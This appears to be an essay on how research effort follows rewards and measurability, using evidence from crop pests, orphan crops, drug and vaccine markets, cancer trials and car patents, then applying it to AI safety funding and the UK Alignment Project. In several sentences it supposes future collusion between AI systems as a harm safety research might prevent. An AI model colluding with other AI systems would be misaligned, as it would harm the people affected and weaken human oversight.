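In an earlier version of the paper, Moscona and Sastry (2022) use corn as an example. The corn rootworm does so much damage in the United States that its nickname is the "Billion-Dollar Bug", and companies have developed genetically modified corn that is poisonous to it. This corn is less effective against the maize stalk borer, which lives in sub-Saharan Africa and destroys an estimated 10 percent of Kenya's corn every year. In a 2021 essay, *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, Moscona counts 5,334 biotechnology patents on the rootworm and the European maize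 borer, another pest of rich countries, and five on the maize stalk borer.

To find out whether corn is typical, Moscona and Sastry used a database of known crop pests, compiled from published research, that lists where each pest lives and which plants it attacks. They then counted the agricultural patents that mention each pest by name. Moscona (2023) presented these averages from the 2022 version:

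| Patents counted | Pests compared | Patents per pest |
|---|---|---|
| By inventors in one country | Present in that country | 1.7 |
| By inventors in one country | Absent from that country | 0.1 |
| Worldwide | Present in the United States | 57.2 |
| Worldwide | Absent from the United States | 11.1 |
| Worldwide | Found only in the United States | 42.1 |
| Worldwide | Found only in India | 1.9 |
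| Worldwide | Found only in Brazil | 1.0 |

Inventors mostly work on pests in their own country, and because a few rich countries produce most patents, the world's patents concentrate on the pests of those countries. The last three rows cover only pests found in a single country, so US pests can't have more patents in those rows just because they are also common elsewhere. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of effort, since a company can file many patents on one product.

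It is harder to show that this hurts farmers elsewhere, because poor countries also have worse roads, less credit and weaker governments, any of which could lower yields. Moscona and Sastry therefore compare different crops within the same country. For each crop and pair of countries, they calculate a pest mismatch, which is high if the crop faces mostly different pests in the two countries.

Suppose Kenya's maize shares few pests with American maize, while its wheat shares most of its pests with American wheat. Bad roads would hold back both crops. If Kenya produces less maize relative to wheat than other countries do, bad roads don't explain the difference well, but a lack of suitable technology might.

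Moscona and Sastry first studied the movement of seed between countries, using an international registry that records where each legally protected plant variety first appeared and where else breeders introduced it. In the 2022 version of their paper, pest mismatch reduces this transfer by 30 percent for the median crop and pair of countries. The registry omits many African countries because they do not grant such protection, but household surveys from eight African countries also show that farmers adopt less improved seed where the mismatch is greater.

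The effect on output was large. When a crop's mismatch with the leading research countries was one standard deviation higher, its production was 0.43 standard deviations lower. Because places with unfamiliar pests may also have the wrong soil or climate for the crop, Moscona and Sastry also allowed for the yields that an agronomic model predicts from local conditions, and the estimate was similar. Mismatch with countries that do little research had no effect on average, as one would expect if the damage comes from missing research. They found similar effects between states within India and within Brazil.

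They also studied the Green Revolution, an effort mainly in the 1960s and 1970s to breed high-yielding crops for developing countries, which moved research to new breeding centres. Production expanded more in places whose pests resembled those around the new centres.

In the 2025 paper, Moscona and Sastry combine such estimates with a model of world farming and conclude that inappropriate technology explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. The corresponding calculation in the 2022 version assumes that inventors know as much about neglected pests as about those of the leading research countries, a scenario they call intentionally extreme. This calculation measures how much farmers lose from the missing knowledge, and a funder would still need to subtract the cost of producing that knowledge.

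In Moscona and Sastry's model, inventors favour local pests partly because they have local knowledge, test fields and genetic material. A scientist in Iowa may therefore be right that the stalk borer is hard to work on from there, so the result does not imply that individual researchers chose badly. In that case, the rival explanation, that researchers go where progress is possible, is partly correct, but the loss to African farmers is just as large. A funder could reduce that loss by paying for laboratories and test fields in Africa, which would make the problem easier to work on as well as better rewarded.

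### Orphan crops

Maize gets a great deal of research, although some of its pests do not. Other crops get little research of any kind, including those agronomists call orphan crops, which many people in poor countries depend on but breeders have largely ignored.

Farmers can hope to borrow some technology from rich countries if their crop is also important there. This is harder for farmers who grow teff, the grain Ethiopians use to make their flat bread. Teff's thin stems tend to fall over, especially on fertilised land. Breeders solved a similar problem in wheat by developing shorter plants, but that doesn't help teff growers, who have to wait for breeders to do comparable work on teff.

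The distribution of research spending makes such neglect likely. According to Moscona's essay, the United States accounts for 25 percent of the world's research investment of all kinds, and Africa and South Asia together for 3.6 percent. Private farm research is even more unevenly distributed. More than half of it takes place in North America, as Moscona and Sastry note in the 2022 version, and most countries in sub-Saharan Africa have none. Public and non-profit farm research is also concentrated in wealthy countries, so it doesn't make up the difference.

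An orphan crop, meaning one that has received little research, may not warrant more, because breeders may have little chance of improving it. Surveys and field trials can give a funder a rough idea of how much food farmers are losing and what breeding could achieve.

### Rice research and national needs

Another way to look for misallocation is to compare research topics directly with people's needs. *The Relation between Research Priorities and Societal Demands* (Ciarli and Ràfols, 2018) does this for rice. Grouping terms that tend to appear together in publications from 1983 to 2012 produced six topics: pests and weeds, plant nutrition and yields, traditional genetics, genomics, human nutrition and food technology, and production practices. The study measures a country's priorities by each topic's share of its papers, and needs by statistics such as rice yields, exports, fertiliser use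 and the calories people get from rice.

Across 16 countries and 28 years, countries' needs explained their research priorities only to a limited extent. As their needs would suggest, countries with low yields published relatively more on plant nutrition, traditional genetics and production practices. But countries where rice supplied a large share of calories did significantly less work on food technology, traditional genetics and genomics. This second result disappeared when Ciarli and Ràfols compared research with needs in earlier years. Genomics had become the topic with the most publications, and it was the least related to any measure of need.

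There can be good reasons for a weak match. Genomics results are useful across borders, so a country might sensibly specialise in genomics for the benefit of others, or leave that research to them. People who eat a lot of rice may need cheaper rice more than new food technology. Ciarli and Ràfols do not claim there is one best way to set priorities, and they measure whether research followed perceived problems, not what it achieved. Their evidence of harm is therefore weaker than the pest study's, but it does show that priorities can diverge from users' needs in a field with an explicit practical purpose.

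They suggest several reasons, including path dependence, the influence of international organisations and scientists' ideas about which questions are interesting, but their data cannot distinguish between them.

### Yield trials and the Green Revolution

In yield trials, breeders grow several crop varieties side by side and weigh the harvest. The results are easiest to interpret when everything except the variety is the same. During the Green Revolution, breeders usually ran these trials on research stations with irrigation, fertiliser and pest control. Farmers were supposed to make their own fields as much like the station as they could.

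*How to Improve the Social Benefits of Agricultural Research*, a critical essay in the journal *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that this helped to direct breeding towards the needs of richer farmers. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Variety A yields 6 tonnes a hectare on the research station and 1 tonne on a dry, unfertilised farm, while variety B yields 4 tonnes on the station and 1.5 tonnes on the farm. A breeder who sees only the station trial will choose A. The trial is accurate, and A is better for farmers with water and fertiliser, but a poor farmer without them would get 50% more from B.

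Norman Borlaug's wheat varieties are the most famous product of this approach. Farmers grew them successfully in Latin America, India, Pakistan and parts of Africa and the Middle East, and breeders called them broadly adapted. The critics say the varieties did well at many latitudes but needed fertiliser and irrigation. Broad adaptation was much less successful in maize, rice and winter wheat.

Trials on ordinary farms would have been more realistic, but they are harder to interpret because neighbouring fields differ in soil, slope, weeds and the previous year's crop. In about 2,000 soybean trials on farms in ten African countries, yields varied more from field to field than between countries or years. Some scientists therefore dismiss on-farm research as lacking rigour. The critics reply that small farmers have to cope with exactly this variation. In 372 trials on farms in Mali, yields depended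 strongly on the previous crop and on the soil type, as farmers classified it. From this, the researchers could tell where each new variety was likely to succeed.

Historians and agronomists still disagree about how to judge the Green Revolution. The popular account is that it prevented mass famine. Critics point out that India's food production had been rising for more than 15 years before its farmers adopted the new wheat in 1967, that wheat displaced legumes, which are more nutritious, and that the gains went mostly to larger farms.

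The earlier growth in India is weaker evidence than it may seem, because production might not have kept rising at the same rate without the new varieties. Moscona and Sastry's results suggest that moving research to the tropics raised output there. Higher output can also help poor people who never plant the new seed, by lowering the price of the food they buy. So the programme may have done a great deal of good even if the critics are right that station trials favoured richer farmers. Neither side's evidence settles the better question of whether breeders could have done more for poor farmers with the same money.

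The critics see a similar problem in how donors now judge CGIAR, the international network of agricultural research centres that grew out of the Green Revolution. Since the 1980s, CGIAR has often shown its impact by counting the farmers who adopt a new variety. A farmer who plants a ten-metre square under researchers' supervision may count as an adopter, even after going back to the old variety the next season. Most projects last three to five years, with annual evaluations, so researchers have reason to choose work that produces adopters quickly.

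Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this problem, in which rewarding measurable work draws effort away from other work. The critics rely mainly on cases and descriptions of how donors operate. They do not compare similar projects with and without adoption targets, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Comparing farms with AI safety

Several mechanisms found in farm research could also operate in safety research. Existing code and benchmarks make familiar safety problems easier to study, just as test fields and breeding lines do for familiar pests. A station trial resembles a benchmark because both allow a fair comparison under conditions that may differ from those of real use. Pest mismatch may also have an equivalent, since researchers test most defences on today's chatbots, and a method suited to them may work poorly on systems with a different design.

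Hayami and Ruttan's account of public research also raises the question of who can press safety researchers for help. Farmers know when a crop fails, and in some countries they have strong associations. AI companies can likewise explain what they need from safety research and pay for it. But people who might be harmed in ten years by collusion between AI systems do not know that they will be affected, so they can't organise.

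The pest study's greatest strength is that Moscona and Sastry could measure need separately from research. A pest's range comes from ecological records and does not depend on how many patents mention it. Economists who disagree about the damage from the stalk borer can check Kenya's harvest. The comparison with AI safety is weakest here, because most safety problems have no such independent measure. Experts disagree about how much harm a solution would prevent, and many who give an opinion also used it to choose their own work.

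Crop losses recur every season, so breeders can learn from them. The worst outcomes that safety researchers worry about have not happened, and some may never happen. A funder could still apply the farm method to harms that already occur, such as fraud or cyberattacks carried out with AI, by comparing the damage each causes with the number of people working to prevent it. Relying on this comparison alone would leave no funding for problems that have not yet caused damage.

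## Natural experiments in medicine, energy and grant-funded science

In medicine and energy, the reward for solving a problem often changes for reasons unrelated to the science. For example, an ageing population, a new vaccination rule or a fuel tax can make a product more profitable without making it easier to develop. Economists call these events natural experiments because nobody arranged them as tests, but they change the reward and leave most other things unchanged.

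### Drugs for an ageing population

A good drug creates its own market, so a large market may be the result of successful research rather than its cause. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. They measured how use of each type of drug varies with age, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how each market would have changed as people aged and incomes grew. When the large baby-boom generation reached middle age, the potential market for drugs used at that age grew whether or not the drugs had improved.

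Companies brought out more new drugs where the market was growing and fewer where it was shrinking. A 1 percent increase in the potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. The same increase went with a rise of about 4 percent in actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales.

Later work suggests a weaker response. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* estimates that, in a market of average size, one more new drug requires $1.8 billion in extra revenue over the life of its patent. According to the paper, a 1 percent larger market could plausibly bring well under half a percent more new drugs, because approval is becoming more expensive and companies may already have made the easy discoveries. Both studies find that companies respond to market size, but they differ by a factor of two or more on how strongly.

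Drug companies also seem to plan far ahead. Research typically takes 10 to 15 years to lead to an approved drug, yet the number of drugs with new active ingredients was most closely related to the size of the market at approval and five years later. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responds to expected changes in the market 10 to 20 years in advance. Distant rewards can therefore direct research if inventors can foresee them. But population forecasts are unusually reliable, and AI companies have no similar way to predict how much customers will eventually pay for protection against, for example, collusion between AI systems.

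The study is good evidence that research responds to rewards, but it does not show that research goes to the wrong problems, because a drug with more patients is both more profitable and more useful.

### Vaccines and the late stages of research

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studies three American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government began to protect manufacturers from lawsuits over childhood vaccines against polio, diphtheria and tetanus, whooping cough, and measles, mumps and rubella. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended that all infants be vaccinated against hepatitis B, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. All three policies were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines, and none was a response to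 scientific progress.

Finkelstein compared these vaccines with vaccines against diseases that the policies did not affect. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials. The increase began about a year after a policy started and lasted until the data ended in 1999. Companies invested about 6 cents more per year for each extra dollar of annual revenue they expected.

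Finkelstein found no increase in patents or in new animal tests, which come earlier in development than clinical trials, so higher profits may have led companies to finish projects based on existing knowledge but not to look for new ideas. However, the evidence is weak, because researchers patent few of their basic discoveries about vaccines and the records of animal tests are incomplete. Acemoglu points out that the huge demand for Covid-19 vaccines did bring new science as well as new products.

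Finkelstein estimates that the additional research was socially wasteful for most of the six diseases, although the waste was small. The waste came from business stealing, in which a firm takes customers from a rival without giving them much that is new. Bryan and Williams give the example of a heart drug that is only slightly better than existing ones but captures nearly the whole market. For one of Finkelstein's diseases, however, the new research had larger benefits than vaccinating more people with the old vaccine.

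All six diseases already had a vaccine, so the policies rewarded companies for improving existing products. Similarly, if a safety funder offered more money for filters that block dangerous replies, many teams would probably respond within a year or two, and some would produce filters much like those already available. The same money might do little for problems where there is no existing method to improve.

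### Cancer trials and quick stand-ins for survival

The nearest parallel to safety benchmarks comes from cancer research. Before a company can sell a cancer drug in the United States, it usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. The company can show this quickly if most patients would die within a year or two, but has to follow them for many years if most would live for a decade.

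*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011. One enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body, about 20 percent of whom survive for five years. It took three years, and a private company paid for it. The other enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 80 percent of whom survive for five years. It took 18 years, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for it.

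To find out whether these two trials were typical, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with data on how long patients lived.

| Purpose of the trial | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has returned | Few (no exact figure) | 17,679 |
| Treat cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
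| Treat cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevent cancer | Does not apply | About 500 |

The pattern is much the same after a rough adjustment for years of life lost at each stage. It also appears when Budish and colleagues compare individual cancers. Companies and public funders run about 9 percent fewer trials for cancers whose five-year survival rate is 10 percentage points higher.

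This does not yet show that the wait discourages research, because early cancers might be harder to study or patients might be less willing to pay for treatment. Blood cancers provide a way to check because regulators accept a surrogate endpoint for them, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Doctors count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether the disease has gone into remission, so a company does not have to wait to see how long patients live. The regulator approved 92 percent of blood cancer drugs in the study's sample on the basis of a surrogate, compared with 53 percent of drugs for other cancers.

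The number of trials falls as survival rises, except among blood cancers. Blood cancers have about 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. But where patients die quickly and a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers have about the same number of trials. If blood cancers had more trials because they were easier to treat, they should have more in those cases too.

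A sensible planner would also prefer a quick project to a slow one, all else being equal. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private trials with public ones. Both become rarer as the wait gets longer, but private trials decline much more steeply. This suggests that companies avoid slow research more than society would want, although information on who paid is missing for about half the trials. Case histories also support this, since all six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

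Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each, because long trials discouraged research. They assume that other cancers would have attracted research as blood cancers did if their trials had been equally short. The comparison also can't show whether companies added trials on blood cancers or moved them from other cancers. If they moved some, a surrogate endpoint for every cancer would increase research by less than the estimate implies.

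Patents are one reason companies dislike waiting. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file long before they have a product to sell. If a company files just before an 18-year trial, it has two years left to sell the drug without competition, compared with 17 years after a three-year trial. Managers may also care too much about quick results. Budish and colleagues can't tell which reason matters more.

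Patents matter little to most safety researchers, but many face other deadlines. Someone with a three-year grant needs results before it runs out, and a doctoral student needs papers before graduating. A benchmark helps both, as a blood count helps a drug company, because it turns a question that might take decades to settle into one they can answer this month. We should therefore expect more work on safety problems that have a benchmark than on equally important ones that don't.

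In the cancer study, this pull was beneficial because the surrogate brought research to patients with long survival times, whom companies otherwise tended to neglect. Work on a measurable problem can also help with other problems. In the 1940s, the pathologist Sidney Farber tested folic acid antagonists on leukaemia, partly because he could see from white blood cell counts whether they were working. His results led to modern chemotherapy. Developing a good measure for a neglected problem might therefore help it as much as a new grant programme would.

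However, the measure has to be valid. Scientists and regulators accept the blood cancer surrogates because remission closely tracks survival, which they can check by following patients for longer. Safety researchers can run similar checks for harms that already happen, such as whether chatbots with poor jailbreak scores are used in more crimes. But they can't check whether today's honesty tests predict the behaviour of a future system capable of causing a catastrophe. An invalid benchmark could attract just as many researchers as a valid one, and their work would do little to prevent the harm.

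### Clean and dirty car engines

A fuel tax makes electric cars more attractive to drivers but does not make batteries easier to design. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) uses differences in fuel prices to study the patents of 3,412 firms between 1986 and 2005. It classes patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

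Carmakers sell in different countries, so a tax in one country affects some more than others. Aghion and colleagues estimated each firm's exposure to fuel prices from the countries where it had taken out patents before 1986. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices would count twice as much as German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Because the weights come from earlier years, a firm's later inventions could not affect them.

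When a firm faced 10 percent higher fuel prices, it filed about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. The rise in one kind and the fall in the other are strong evidence that prices change the direction of research.

The study also measures path dependence. A firm with 10 percent more past clean patents later filed about 3 percent more new ones, and the equivalent figure for dirty patents was between 5 and 6 percent. If other firms in the countries where its inventors worked had 10 percent more clean patents, the firm filed 2.7 percent more of its own, while 10 percent more dirty patents among those other firms reduced its clean patents by 1.7 percent.

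Firms with many dirty-engine patents also filed somewhat more clean patents than firms with little experience of either kind, so experience with dirty engines did not keep firms out of clean research altogether.

Government research subsidies for energy-efficient transport had a less encouraging effect. They increased patents for making ordinary engines more fuel-efficient but did not significantly increase clean patents. Most of the money had gone to energy efficiency rather than to more radical alternatives, so the result suggests that researchers do the work a grant programme pays for, whatever its larger aim. It doesn't show that subsidies can't redirect research.

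Rules can also redirect research. In *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, Rozendaal and Vollebergh study car patents from 2000 to 2016 and find that standards for fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions consistently encouraged zero-emission technology. Aghion and colleagues had found no significant effect on clean patents from limits on other exhaust pollutants, which carmakers can often meet by improving an ordinary engine. The effect of a rule may therefore depend as much on what it measures as on how strict it is.

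Higher prices can change the direction of research without increasing the total amount. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, whose study Acemoglu reviews, used old Sears catalogues to track the cost and energy use of air conditioners and water heaters. As energy became more expensive, the models on sale became more energy-efficient, but the overall pace of improvement did not change significantly. Manufacturers had given up some progress on cost to reduce energy use.

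### Estimates for automation, medicine and cars

The two-sector model described earlier depends on σ, which measures how easily buyers can switch between sectors, and δ, which measures path dependence. Acemoglu estimates both for three fields. To estimate δ, he compares the number of new patents or papers of one kind with the number that already exist. A δ of 1 means that twice as many existing patents go with twice as many new ones, and a δ of 0 means that the number of existing patents makes no difference.

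He then gets σ from the long-run response of research to the size of the market, which the model says should equal:

(σ − 1)/(1 − δσ)

The market for automation grows when a country's workforce ages and leaves fewer people to do manual work. A 1 percent increase in ageing shifts technology towards automation by 1.14 percent in the long run. If δ is 0.23, σ must be about 1.69 to produce this response. The paper uses a similar formula for cars, with fuel prices.

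| | Automation | Medicine | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Patents in 66 countries | Papers on 279 diseases in 193 countries | Patents of 3,412 firms |
| Path dependence δ | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Elasticity of substitution σ | 1.69 | 1.10 | 2.73 |
| Exponent σ/(1 − δσ) | 2.8 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Technologies compared | Automation and other technology | Treatment and prevention | Dirty and clean engines |
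| Source of the distortion | Workers lose 7% | Markups of 170% and 46% | Climate damage of 13% |
| Best technology ratio, as a multiple of the actual one | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Estimated loss of welfare | 1% | 6% | 3% |

For cars, for example, the last two rows mean that the best ratio of dirty to clean technology would be less than half the actual ratio, and that the difference makes people as much worse off as losing 3 percent of their consumption. In medicine, the loss is a share of health care consumption only. The figure for cars counts only climate damage in the United States. If Acemoglu includes damage to the rest of the world, the best ratio falls to almost zero, so a planner would almost stop developing dirty engines.

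The exponent, which measures how strongly research responds to rewards, explains why medicine and cars end up with similar distortions. Sellers' markups are nearly four times as high for treatment as for prevention, while the climate damage from dirty engines is only 13 percent of their value. But car research responds so strongly to rewards that even a small error in the reward has a large effect on the technology.

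Acemoglu presents these results as suggestive, and they vary. In other versions of the automation estimate, the best ratio is as low as 0.34. The figures for medicine need particular caution because he estimated δ and σ from research on different diseases, then used them to compare prevention with treatment. He also measured the distortion another way, using data on 71 medical technologies. Preventive ones gave about 60 percent more healthy life per dollar, which makes the best ratio 0.58 instead of 0.43.

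Research responds to rewards so differently in the three fields that none of them can supply numbers for safety research. Arb Research estimates that alignment training has 50 times as many staff as some small research agendas. If safety researchers responded to rewards as car companies do, a reward 2.3 times as high would explain that difference. The reward would have to be about six times as high with the automation figures, and about 34 times as high with the figures for medicine.

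### Moving scientists who have nothing to sell

Most of this evidence concerns companies with products. Acemoglu's medical data cover scientific papers, which makes them closer to the situation of many safety researchers. When the harm a disease does in a country rises by 1 percent, that country's research on the disease rises by only 0.11 percent in the long run. Acemoglu and Linn found that new drugs respond far more strongly to sales. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one measures the response to need and the other the response to money, but it would not be surprising if scientists responded less to need than companies do to customers. Acemoglu also cites work showing that medical research worldwide follows the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones.

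Publicly funded researchers also face the pressures that affect companies. In the cancer study, publicly funded trials became rarer as the wait for results grew, though less steeply than private ones. Other work that Acemoglu cites suggests that how funders choose topics matters. The US Defense Department's traditional research contracts became less effective over time, while contracts that gave open-ended support for new areas produced more successful inventions. In China, top-down incentives for academics significantly distorted what they studied.

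A grant may also have to be large to change what a scientist works on. In 2020 the economist Kyle Myers used calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to move scientists to new topics, and found that even a small change takes substantial funding. This makes sense if scientists who switch have to learn new methods, find new collaborators and give up some of the advantage they have built up in their old field.

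Safety researchers probably face switching costs of this kind too. An interpretability expert who moves to multi-agent safety has to learn much of the literature from scratch and may publish little for a year, so a salary that would attract a new graduate might not attract the expert. If few researchers leave a crowded area, that is also weaker evidence that current priorities are right, because they may be staying because moving is hard rather than because they think the area is still the best place to work.

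Newcomers have less to lose by choosing a neglected problem, so a growing field can shift its focus more easily. Suppose that 1 percent of safety researchers work on some problem and that the field grows by 20 percent in a year, roughly the rate Arb Research estimates. If every newcomer chose that problem, its share would rise to 17.5 percent without anyone changing topic. No funder could direct all newcomers, and a neglected problem may not have enough experienced people to supervise them. But if only a tenth of them chose it, its share would still rise to 2.5 percent.

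### The streetlight effect

Information can also keep researchers from working on a better problem, even when it is correct and nobody pays them to follow it. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Suppose, for example, that five researchers can each choose one of five projects. One project is worth 100, one is worth 60 and three are worth 20, but nobody knows which is which. If each researcher picks at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one finds the best project, and the others can then build on it. Now suppose someone publishes accurate data showing which project is worth 60. The other four are worth 40 on average, so a researcher who wants a good result this year will choose the 60. If all five do this, nobody finds the project worth 100.

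Each member of the group would gain if a colleague explored, but the colleague would have to accept a lower expected result by exploring. The data makes the group do worse, even though it would help a person working alone for a single year. Data on a bad project would not have this effect, since it would give everyone a reason to look elsewhere.

The economist Johannes Hoelzemann and his colleagues tested this in an experiment where they set the value of every option. Participants were less likely to find the best option when they saw the value of one that was good but not the best than when they saw no data. The researchers also studied genetics, where early evidence about a moderately promising gene can draw scientists away from more important ones. The genetic evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the data to genes at random.

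A benchmark can act as this kind of data. When a paper shows that a new training method improves a benchmark score, other researchers learn that work on the method will probably produce a publishable result. They know much less about what an untested approach to scalable oversight would produce. Some critics say alignment research has this problem.

The experiment also suggests that a benchmark for a moderately important problem could do more damage than one for a trivial problem, because researchers would have good reason to be satisfied with working on that problem. But Hoelzemann and his colleagues knew that a better option existed because they had included one in the experiment. A safety funder can't be sure of this, and so has to accept that some of the people it pays to work where there is no data may find nothing.

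## Funding records for AI safety research

Funders decide how many safety researchers have the money to explore areas without data, and often which problems they explore. Public records are better at showing how much funders spend than which problems the money supports. AI companies do not publish how much they spend on each safety problem.

### Charities, companies and governments

Most of the charitable money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (which includes training new researchers) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

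The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, has estimates for 11 funders. These are six of them:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Interests within AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical research, policy and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors and runs its own AI funds |
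| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly extinction risk, including limits on AI development |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

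Coefficient Giving accounts for over 70 percent of the bulletin's total for 2025 and a little over half of the total expected for 2026. The figures are rough, and the bulletin counts some money twice because funders give to each other's programmes. The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes.

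The totals also depend on what counts as safety research. The news site Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, analysed the charity's 2024 grants and estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that around $12 million went to technical alignment and oversight projects. That is about 7 percent of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for the same year under its broader heading. Funding for alignment theory could therefore be scarce even while the published totals were growing quickly.

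Coefficient Giving describes some of its largest grants but does not break down its total by research problem. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new non-profit that combines alignment theory with experiments, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped establish research on AI control. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gets $68 million over three years, partly to expand its work on benchmarks. An initial $10 million will help set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

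More than half the money in these four grants goes to Resolution and the mathematicians, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that funders pay only for results they can score. But Coefficient Giving chose these examples itself, and they add up to less than a third of what it expects to commit in 2026.

Company spending is the largest gap in the records. The staff percentages from Arb Research are a rough substitute for budgets, but they leave out the cost of computing and don't show what each team works on. If each of the 500 or more people working on alignment training cost an employer $1 million a year in pay and computing (an invented figure), companies would spend at least $500 million on that area alone, more than Coefficient Giving committed to all its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2025. In that case, charitable grants could shift heavily towards theory without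 much changing the overall direction of research.

Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder of Resolution who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described the leading companies' research in general terms in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He guessed that they all rely on some mixture of character training, which teaches a model to behave well in general, scalable oversight and close monitoring. If so, scalable oversight gets more attention than the small agendas in Arb Research's survey suggest.

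Resolution argues that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Its founders know this research well, but they also raise money by arguing that it leaves gaps. Outsiders cannot check how large those gaps are without access to company budgets.

Government grants are much smaller than Coefficient Giving's. The best-documented government programme is the UK's £27 million (about $36 million) Alignment Project. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency also runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme.

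### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, when the first awards were announced. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes these awards.

The project's research agenda has two goals: to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and to stop those that do. It divides the work by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. UK AISI wrote that it had deliberately focused on areas that the safety community underrates. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, told users of a theorem-proving forum that a core theme was to bring in more experts in complexity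 theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute), learning dynamics and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria for the first stage of selection:

- Relevance: the proposal addresses a well-defined problem that fits the project's aims.
- Feasibility: the team can reach its goals with the time and budget it requests.
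- Innovation: the work goes beyond small improvements to existing methods.
- Actionability: the research will have "clear, tangible outputs" and a way to reach people who can use them.
- Delivery: the team has the expertise and track record to do the work.

None of these criteria requires a benchmark score, and a proof could count as a tangible output. But they favour problems that someone can already state clearly. A researcher who wants to spend two years working out the right question would struggle to show feasibility or promise a tangible output. Under the guidance, UK AISI will normally pay grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, any reward tied to visible results draws effort towards those results, so these payment terms could draw researchers towards work that produces something to report.

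UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13. The published timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the first-stage results, which left reviewers little time to consider an unfamiliar idea. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an assigned researcher. Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million, and the £27 million total averages £450,000 per project.

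OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers, but the announcements do not include the amounts they gave. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

A company that helps pay for research might want a say in its direction. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the project to fund more proposals that reviewers had already vetted. UK AISI's guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI joined after the project began and may not have used this right, but the scores that would show whether it did are not public.

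OpenAI also says that companies are best placed to do work that needs access to the newest models and a lot of computing, while independent teams should test different assumptions and explore conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas. A company can therefore reasonably spend little on theory itself and still want others to work on it. Outside funders' preference for theory may also be partly a response to what companies already do.

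UK AISI publishes a full list of the awards. Ten of them appear in more detail in its own announcement and in those of three other institutions. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects, which get $165,000 each for a year. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers two, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen describes one that will support five full-time researchers for two years. Sorted by area, the ten are:

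| Area | Awards | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Learning theory and training | 3 | A training method with more predictable results; simulated physics data for studying how models learn; a mathematical model of how training produces misalignment |
| Economics and game theory | 2 | Rules and incentives for AI systems in use; safety guarantees where several AI agents interact |
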